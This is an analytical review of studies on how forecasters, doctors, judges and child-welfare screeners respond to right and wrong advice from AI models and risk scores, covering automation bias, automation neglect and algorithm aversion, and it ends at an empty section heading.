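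Being told about an algorithm's errors may be enough to make people avoid it. In the follow-up, 47 per cent chose a model they could not change for the airline task after learning its average error. Logg and colleagues did not tell their participants the algorithm's average error, and 66 per cent chose the algorithm over themselves. The comparison is rough, because the follow-up involved 20 forecasts and Logg's experiment only one.

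### Forecasting real events with a language model

Forecasters can question a language model and ask for its reasons, which they cannot do with these statistical models. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) had 991 online participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Participants earned $5, and three of the most accurate won $100. One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from November 2023, instructed to reason like an exceptionally accurate human forecaster. A second group could consult the same model, instructed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened. The control group had an older, weaker chatbot that gave no forecasts.

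Average error was 24 per cent lower than in the control group for people with the good assistant and 28 per cent lower for those with the deliberately biased one. The difference between the two assistants was not significant. In an analysis that was not originally planned, the researchers left out one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, on which people with the good assistant did badly. The reductions were then 41 per cent with the good assistant and 29 per cent with the biased one, and the difference was significant.

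When the researchers put the six questions directly to both assistants, the one designed to give bad advice was further from the truth on every question, and it overestimated the number of migrants by 471 per cent. Yet its users were more accurate than the good assistant's users on three of the questions. They may have discounted its wilder figures, or got better ones by questioning it further. The experiment cannot settle this because the researchers did not record users' first estimates, which are needed to calculate the weight of advice.

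The study also cannot show how common aversion to such assistants is, because participants had to use the chatbot at least once and the researchers excluded those who did not. The comparison was with a weaker chatbot, so it does not show how much either assistant would help someone who would otherwise work alone.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) tested newer language models. Working in teams of three, 78 people forecast the answers to questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. The questions were due to resolve between November 2025 and January 2026. Twelve teams worked without a model, and the other 14 each had one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. The people with a model fell into three groups: "Automators" mostly adopted its answer, "Validators" used it to check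 their own guess, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it.

The paper concludes, as its title states, that people's skills matter more than the model's test scores. But with fourteen teams spread over four models, each model had only three or four teams on average, which is too few to show that the choice of model matters little. People also chose their own way of working, and that choice was correlated with their skills. If the Automators forecast worse than the Cyborgs, it could be because they deferred to the model or because they were weaker forecasters to begin with.

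## Doctors given wrong AI advice

A doctor who follows a bad forecast may leave a patient untreated or give her treatment she does not need, while a participant in an online experiment loses only a small bonus. Researchers therefore test how doctors respond to wrong advice on old scans and invented patients, for which the researchers already know the right answer.

### Counting right judgements that become wrong

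The clearest method is the two-step design described earlier, in which doctors judge each case before and after seeing advice, some of it deliberately wrong. The key measure is how many correct first judgements doctors change to wrong ones. It excludes judgements that were wrong from the start, since the advice did not cause those errors.

Some researchers count automation bias more loosely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, counts any trainee's answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion, even if the trainee would have made the same mistake alone.

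The result also depends on the denominator. Suppose 100 doctors each judge four scans, and the AI is wrong about one of them. Seventy doctors judge that scan correctly on their own, but 14 of them switch to the AI's wrong answer after seeing it. A researcher could report this as 20 per cent of the doctors who had been right, 14 per cent of all the doctors who saw the wrong advice, or 3.5 per cent of all 400 assisted judgements.

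Some doctors will change their minds on a second look even without advice, so a careful experiment needs a control group that judges twice without it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This is some evidence that two-step experiments understate doctors' reliance on AI.

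### Radiologists with more and less experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate the likelihood of cancer in 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong. The last column of this table combines the published results for right and wrong suggestions.

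| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
| Someone who always followed the suggestion | 100% | 0% | 70% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the supposed AI's suggestion was wrong. But all three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the right suggestions. As a result, the two less experienced groups did worse than someone who followed every suggestion would have done.

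The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so nobody knows how they would have rated the 12 difficult ones without AI. The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, adds that the figures do not transfer directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and the researchers chose its error rate.

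In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without an AI that marked suspected ones. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only 7 times with it. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only a handful of readers, so experience may not protect people as fully as these results suggest.

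*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, on cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 63 per cent of the time alone and 53 per cent with the AI. Accuracy fell by a similar amount among clinicians who had used AI before (from 64 to 55 per cent) and those who had not (from 65 to 55 per cent). When the researchers withheld the AI's doubtful predictions, accuracy on these cases was 62 per cent, close to the unaided level. Withholding predictions also led clinicians to miss conditions more often.

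A doctor who changes her rating after seeing an AI's output may be deferring to it, or may have noticed something she missed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, trainee radiologists rated mammograms again after seeing an AI's assessment and gave reasons for any change. When they changed the rating, some said that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and about as many said that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Looking again at an overlooked shadow is a good use of the AI, and it teaches a trainee more about the image than feeling surer merely because the AI agrees.

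### Anchoring and time pressure in pathology

Pathologists estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, because a genetic test may miss a mutation if the share is too low. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) further analyses the experiment described earlier, in which 28 pathology experts did this task. They estimated the share in 20 images without AI help and did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half of each round, they had only ten seconds per image. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The researchers did not plant these errors.

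An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure, because one common genetic test needs at least that share. By this standard, more of the experts' switches to the AI's side were wrong than right. But the average error across all estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. An expert who moves from 70 to 55 per cent when the true figure is 50 cuts her error by 15 points, but this does not count as a right switch because both estimates are on the correct side of 25 per cent.

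Rosbach and colleagues also looked for anchoring, which means giving disproportionate weight to a figure one has been shown. They fitted this equation to all 560 assisted estimates:

assisted estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI's estimate

If the AI's figure was 10 points higher, the expert's assisted estimate was 4.4 points higher on average. This can be reasonable, since someone advised by an independent and equally accurate colleague should move about halfway towards the advice. But experts also moved towards the AI's figure, though less far, when it was further from the truth than their own estimate, which is better evidence of anchoring.

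The experiment probably overstates the AI's influence, because no group made a second estimate without it. An expert who guessed far too high at first would probably guess lower two weeks later anyway, which would look like movement towards any roughly correct AI estimate. Some of the wrong switches may also be due to this ordinary variation. The experts did the unaided round first, so practice may explain part of their improvement.

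Right judgements became wrong equally often with and without the time limit, 19 times in 280 in each case. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be chance. There is firmer evidence that people rely on the AI more when hurried. They gave its estimate a weight of 0.48 with the time limit and 0.41 without it, and a separate measure of reliance was also significantly higher under time pressure.

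Experts with more years in the field relied on the AI less. So did those who were more confident in their unaided estimates, though this result was borderline. Experts who were more confident in their assisted estimates had relied on the AI more. It is unclear which came first, since moving towards the AI's figure may make people more confident.

### How radiologists combine an AI's probability with their own

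Doctors can also give an AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to judge how likely various conditions were from past patients' chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw the probabilities from CheXpert, an AI model published in 2019, and sometimes the patient's clinical history. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

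The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, they moved their own 18 per cent closer to them, but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, brought their probabilities 4 per cent closer to the specialists' opinion. Someone who combined both sources perfectly would have been more accurate than 86 per cent of the radiologists.

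The AI did help when it was confident that a condition was absent. It did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range, and these effects cancelled out. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. Their model uses log-odds, which for a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale:

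log-odds with the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without the AI

An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own (d), counting as the AI's evidence only what it adds to what she already knows. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b and d from 68 radiologists who had judged the same X-rays with and without the AI. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight relative to their own. The researchers call this "automation neglect", the reverse of automation bias.

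Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why the AI sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's probability as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist notices a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 50 per cent probability that the patient has it, while the AI estimates 30 per cent. Since 30 is well above 10, she counts the AI's estimate as new evidence for the condition. The strength of that evidence, using natural logarithms, is log(0.3 / 0.7) − log(0.1 / 0.9) = 1.35. Her own log-odds are 0, so if she gives the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26, her log-odds rise to 0.35, or 59 per cent, which is further from the AI's estimate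 than where she started. She should probably have lowered her estimate, because the AI analysed an image with the same shadow and produced a lower probability than hers.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases are best given either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. This conclusion depends on how well radiologists use the AI, which could change with training. The radiologists in the study had seen 50 examples of its output before they began, and 48 per cent of them became more accurate with it. The conclusion also depends on the AI used, which is now several years old.

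### Physicians with a flawed language model

A language model can justify a wrong diagnosis in fluent prose, so researchers have tested whether doctors who know about its weaknesses still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients.

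Reviewers who did not know each physician's group marked the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. NEJM Clinician, a medical news service, reported that about 70 per cent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT.

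These averages include the three patients for whom both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, physicians with flawed advice averaged only 62 per cent on the other three.

The trial shows that the quality of the advice mattered a great deal, but it does not show how much harm the errors did, because it had no group without ChatGPT. Physicians who received a wrong recommendation lost the help of a right one, and they might have made some of the same mistakes alone. The physicians also did not record a diagnosis before consulting ChatGPT, so the researchers could not count how many right judgements became wrong. The course may have reduced the effect without removing it, but the trial had no group without the course for comparison.

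A follow-up trial published in June 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and again put errors into three of six recommendations. All 72 physicians had training in AI and received the flawed advice. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so the physicians were still relying on automated advice, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make them more likely to accept it.

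### How AI can raise average accuracy and still cause errors

In trials that leave an AI's advice unaltered, doctors often do better with it. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, researchers randomly assigned 92 physicians to make treatment and testing decisions with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Those with GPT-4 made better decisions but took longer. An earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant improvement in diagnosis, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

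These results are compatible with automation bias because the average depends on how often the advice is wrong:

change in accuracy = share of right advice × gain − share of wrong advice × loss

In the experiment on selective prediction, the loss from wrong advice was 10 percentage points. Suppose that right advice adds 5 points, and that doctors are equally prone to follow wrong advice however often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, doctors gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 points overall. If it is wrong in half of cases, as in the flawed arm of the Pakistan trial, they lose 2.5 points. They break even when it is wrong in a third of cases.

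*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which each pathologist diagnosed lung tissue both with and without an AI. In the first period, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about 2.5 times as high with the AI. Accuracy got worse in only 32 observations (0.6 per cent), and in 12 of those (0.2 per cent of the total) the pathologist had adopted the AI's error.

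That 0.2 per cent is far below the 7 per cent in Rosbach's experiment, but the difference does not show that the lung pathologists were more vigilant. People have few chances to adopt an AI's errors when it is seldom wrong. Comparing vigilance would require knowing how often pathologists were right on their own when the AI was wrong, and how many of those correct judgements they changed after seeing its advice.

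An AI may also be wrong more often in a hospital than it was in a trial. Rosbach's team trained their AI on one collection of breast-cancer images, and many of its errors arose because images from other collections looked different. A hospital with different equipment or patients could have the same problem, and its doctors might still follow the AI just as readily. An average also gives equal weight to a missed cancer and an unnecessary follow-up scan, though the missed cancer is usually much worse for the patient.

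### Unaided detection after months of using AI

Doctors who use an AI regularly may become worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at several centres that had introduced an AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI before and after its introduction. In the later period, the doctors had been using it regularly for other patients.

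HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news publisher, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise alike, doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients in every hundred.

The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully. Doctors may also have tended to use the AI for people who seemed more likely to have adenomas, in which case they would have found fewer in the remaining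 patients without any loss of skill. The analysis took account of patients' age and sex, but other differences could remain. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to months with or without the AI, and then tested them all without it, would provide much stronger evidence.

In a published reply to the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov, gastroenterologists at Sheba Medical Center in Israel, cite earlier research on automation bias and the difficulty of verifying automated output. Loss of skill is a different problem from automation bias, because the doctors in the study had no AI advice when they missed adenomas. But it could make automation bias harder to correct, because a doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas alone is also less likely to notice one that the AI has failed to mark.

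## Judges and pretrial risk scores

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Her mistake is public if she releases him and he misses his court date or commits a crime, but if she keeps him in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have come back. Researchers therefore can't check judges' decisions against known right answers, as they can when they test doctors.

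American judges often set money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in Kentucky in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The man could not pay the $7,500 bail the judge set, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

### Kentucky's point table

From March 2011 to June 2013, Kentucky used a single checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. A court employee called a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and telephoned a judge, who decided within a few minutes. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, gives the full table, which includes these items:

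| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Does the defendant already have another case pending? | 7 if yes |
| Has he missed court on a felony or misdemeanour charge? | 2 if yes |
| Does he have misdemeanour convictions? | 2 if yes |
| Does he have felony convictions? | 1 if yes |
| Does he have a verified local address, and has he lived in the area for a year? | 2 if no |
| Does he have a verified means of support? | 1 if no |

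A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer told the judge the level but not the total.

Suppose police arrest a man for a minor theft while he is awaiting trial in another case (7 points). He has missed a court date (2), has a misdemeanour conviction (2) and an old felony conviction (1), and has a steady job (0). The officer cannot verify his address (2). His total is 14, so the judge hears "high risk".

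An address counted as verified only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's phone, confirmed it. If five of this man's friends had answered, he would have scored 12 and the judge would have heard "moderate risk". He could not explain this to her, because defendants did not take part in the call.

### Adding a recommendation to a prediction

Until June 2011, the risk level came with no recommendation. A new state law then recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". Most courts introduce predictions and recommendations together, but this law left the point table and the three risk bands unchanged, so Albright could study what happened when a recommendation was added to an existing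 prediction.

The legislature recommended release without money bail in 90 per cent of cases, whereas judges had previously granted it to only 32 per cent of defendants. To match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend it for scores below 4 instead of 14. The cut-off reflected a policy about how many people to release, and the same predictions could have supported a very different policy.

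After the law, judges released about 46 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, up from 31 per cent. The rate did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, who served as the comparison group.

The effect on borderline cases was smaller. After the law, defendants just below the line between 13 and 14 points were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. But the gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges treated "moderate" defendants more gently than "high" ones and because those just above the line more often had a felony conviction. The estimated effect of the recommendation is the difference, 6.2 percentage points, which is an increase of about 40 per cent on a base of 16 per cent. Albright put this increase at 50 per cent in the 2024 version of the paper, and McKay's article repeats that figure.

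Even 40 per cent may be too high, because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, which had been optional. Some judges may have been responding to a prediction they had not heard before. To check this, Albright compared decisions at scores of 5 and 6, where the level changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in lenient decisions there was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 / 9.9). Allowing for the other 20 per cent puts the recommendation's effect on borderline cases at 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40 per cent. This range ignores sampling error, which is considerable because the data cover less than three months before the law.

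Albright also looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had a risk score of zero. Judges could see that these defendants were low-risk without being told the risk level, yet lenient decisions still rose from 66 per cent by about 15 percentage points. A change in the mix of defendants could also explain the rise, because the law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. Albright excluded those offences from the analysis.

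### Blame and other explanations

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In a simple model, a judge compares two costs to herself:

cost of setting money bail = chance that he stays in jail × cost of detaining him

cost of not setting it = chance of misconduct × blame for misconduct

Suppose a defendant has a 50 per cent chance of staying in jail if the judge sets money bail, and a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if she does not. If she counts his detention as a loss of 1 and the blame for misconduct as a loss of 4, her expected loss is 0.5 with bail and 0.8 without it, so she sets bail. If the legislature then recommends leniency and takes half the blame, her expected loss without bail falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so she releases him without it, although her forecast of misconduct is still 20 per cent.

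The paper's rival theory is that a recommendation affects judges only by telling them the prediction. If so, judges who already knew the risk level would not have changed their decisions. The results count against this theory, but they do not establish that blame was the reason judges changed their decisions. "Moderate" ranks a defendant without stating a probability, so a judge may have taken the recommendation to mean that moderate-risk defendants were safer than she had thought. She may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes. She may also have followed the recommendation because overriding it required her to give a reason, even a short one.

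Evidence from elections supports the blame theory more directly. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before a vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. Misconduct by a released defendant is more damaging to a judge when an election is near, even though the algorithm is no more accurate then. Judges may also want to look tough before an election for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

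The Canadian judges and lawyers in the survey described earlier also saw a score as protection. The wish to avoid blame probably explains part of the Kentucky result, though nobody has measured how much. A judge who follows an algorithm to protect herself may keep following it even after she is taught about its errors.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

Kentucky's judges still overrode the recommendation for about half of the defendants it covered, by setting money bail or refusing release, even after the share released without money bail rose 15 points from 31 per cent.

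In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges make decisions more accurate when they override an algorithm's recommendations. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. The judges overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain.

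A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people, even if she agrees with it about who is most dangerous. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

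Some of those defendants were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done. They used the fact that defendants arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. The estimate has three steps:

1. Take all defendants with scores below a certain cut-off. For each judge, plot the share she released against the misconduct rate among those she released.
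2. Draw a straight line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. This gives the expected misconduct rate if every defendant below the cut-off were released.
3. Repeat this for other cut-offs to find how the algorithm would perform at each release rate.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. After allowing for chance variation, Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also estimate that 69 per cent did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

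The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, but the standard error is about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero. The evidence is stronger that some judges are consistently better than others. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted those in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for noise.

To find out what better judges do differently, the researchers divided the 62 judges into two groups. They put judges in the weaker group only if the estimated probability that they did worse than the algorithm was at least 90 per cent, so the better group probably included some who did worse. The better group's overall misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

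Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on the factors it used. They resemble decision-makers B and C in the table at the start. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm ignored. The weaker group was more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. It was also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, although that accusation predicted misconduct better.

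The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate hardly changed after such cases. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, and the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

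These differences suggest what to teach judges, but they do not prove that teaching it would work. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this may be due to chance, because it was the only significant difference among the several background characteristics tested.

### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

The best way to find out whether a risk score changes decisions is to show it to judges in some cases and withhold it in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reports that researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. They tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool that calculates risk from a defendant's age and criminal history. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the tool produces two six-point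 scores, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. The judge also receives an overall recommendation. The case number determined whether the judge saw this information, so the allocation was effectively random.

The judges chose between cash bail and a "signature bond", which releases the defendant without payment. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports the results for 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. But they did not differ significantly from judges who did not see it in how often they were too harsh on people who would not have reoffended, or too lenient with people who did.

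The 70 per cent is not in itself evidence of deference. The assessment may have had a small effect even though the difference was not significant, because a trial of this size could miss one.

The review describes an analysis by Ben-Michael and others, who found that the assessment's recommendations would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) points out that this comparison is harder to make because the assessment never decided alone in the trial.

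This result is compatible with the finding that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than an algorithm, because the two studies involved different tools and places and measured different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. The Wisconsin comparison also tested the cutoff between recommending release and recommending cash bail. A tool can rank people well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them.

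*Triage Score* (2026) describes another trial of the assessment, in four Utah counties. Judges there made the first decision from files alone, without a hearing, so they had less information of their own to weigh against the score.

### Why judges ignore scores

Judges in the same system can treat recommendations very differently. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report from the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15 per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent followed them more than 70 per cent of the time. The judges who followed them most often released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least often, but the defendants assigned to the two groups had the same recidivism rate.

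Anwar and colleagues conclude that the less compliant judges could release more people without endangering the public. This is plausible, and judges in the mid-Atlantic city who released more defendants also did not have higher misconduct rates. But the RAND study compares different judges, so it does not directly show what would happen if a reluctant judge were made to follow the tool.

When judges departed from a recommendation, they often did so because they gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often she followed recommendations, but half of the variation remained unexplained.

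Research with judges suggests other reasons. The philosopher Dasha Pruss studied judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of her study emphasises the influence of the organisations where they worked. A court can adopt a score without its judges making it part of their routine work.

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) examined how judges respond to counterfactual explanations, which state how a defendant's score would differ if some fact about him were different. The objection in the title is understandable, since a judge has to decide about the actual defendant, not a hypothetical one with a cleaner record.

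The same paper explains that local courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose which recommendation goes with each combination of scores, and that their choices usually reflect policy goals, legal requirements and available resources. A judge who ignores a recommendation may therefore accept the forecast but disagree with the policy, and calling that algorithm aversion would be misleading.

### Whether judges defer too much

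Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest" effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance. Besides the Wisconsin trial, they cite a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. They also cite research on a Virginia sentencing tool whose influence on judges declined over time. Its influence should have grown if judges were coming to depend on it.

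Their description of the effects as modest is questionable. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found "small" reductions in incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of defendants would otherwise go to jail, that ratio would lower the proportion jailed to 39 per cent, which is not a small reduction. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

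Kentucky's recommendations had a large effect on judges' decisions about money bail, but a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no impact on incarceration rates, the outcome that reformers care about. The brief's finding is compatible with Albright's result, because some defendants released without money bail would have posted bail and gone home anyway.

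There is less evidence on whether judges defer to wrong advice. Judges often override the tools, so they do not follow them blindly, but they can still adopt the algorithm's errors in other cases. Studies of doctors counted correct judgements that became wrong after the doctor saw the advice. Researchers cannot do this for judges, who usually record only a final decision.

The risk that judges will defer to a tool is probably greatest when it recommends detention, since a judge who follows that advice is unlikely to be blamed. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain. Judges may have been responding partly to the higher score itself, and they still rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain. The evidence suggests that most of the judges did more harm by overriding the algorithm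 than they would have done by following it.

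## Child-welfare screeners who overruled a faulty score

For almost a year and a half from August 2016, a technical fault gave child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, wrong risk scores for some families. Researchers later calculated the correct scores, so they could show that staff had seen wrong ones, which they can seldom do for judges.

### From a telephone call to a score

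When someone reports that a child may be in danger, the county's staff decide whether to investigate the family. State law requires them to investigate allegations of abuse, but they have a choice about most other reports, such as those of neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. An investigator visits the home, and in severe cases a court orders the child's removal.

As Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues describe in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a call screener first gathers information about the family and recommends whether to investigate. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records, such as earlier reports and criminal history, to calculate a score from 1 to 20. Her supervisor sees the report and the score and makes the final decision.

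The first version of the tool, which the county used until November 2018, predicted each child's risk of being reported again within two years if the county did not investigate, and of being removed from home within two years if it did. Staff saw only the highest score across both predictions and all the children in the family. If Anna scored 4 for another report and 15 for removal, and her brother scored 10 and 3, staff would see only the 15.

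If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen labelled the investigation "mandatory". Staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval and a documented reason. A score of 20 for the risk of another report did not trigger this rule.

Later versions predict only removal from the home. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that a high score for the risk of another report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Under its rules, the tool recommends investigation if the score is 18 to 20 and the family has a child under 16. It recommends no investigation if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. In both cases staff see the recommendation but not the score, and supervisors regularly override the recommendation. Investigators never see the score, so it cannot directly influence what they conclude about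 a family.

Allegheny County still uses the tool. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a Department of Human Services page on the county's website, describes the score as the likelihood of "harm" within two years. This is misleading because the score predicts removal from the home, which also depends on what investigators notice and what a judge orders, and a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers.

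*The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), a newsletter article critical of predictive tools in child welfare, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination has been open since 2022 without public findings. It also reports that the federal government has offered $6 million for agencies to try such tools.

### Comparing wrong scores with right ones

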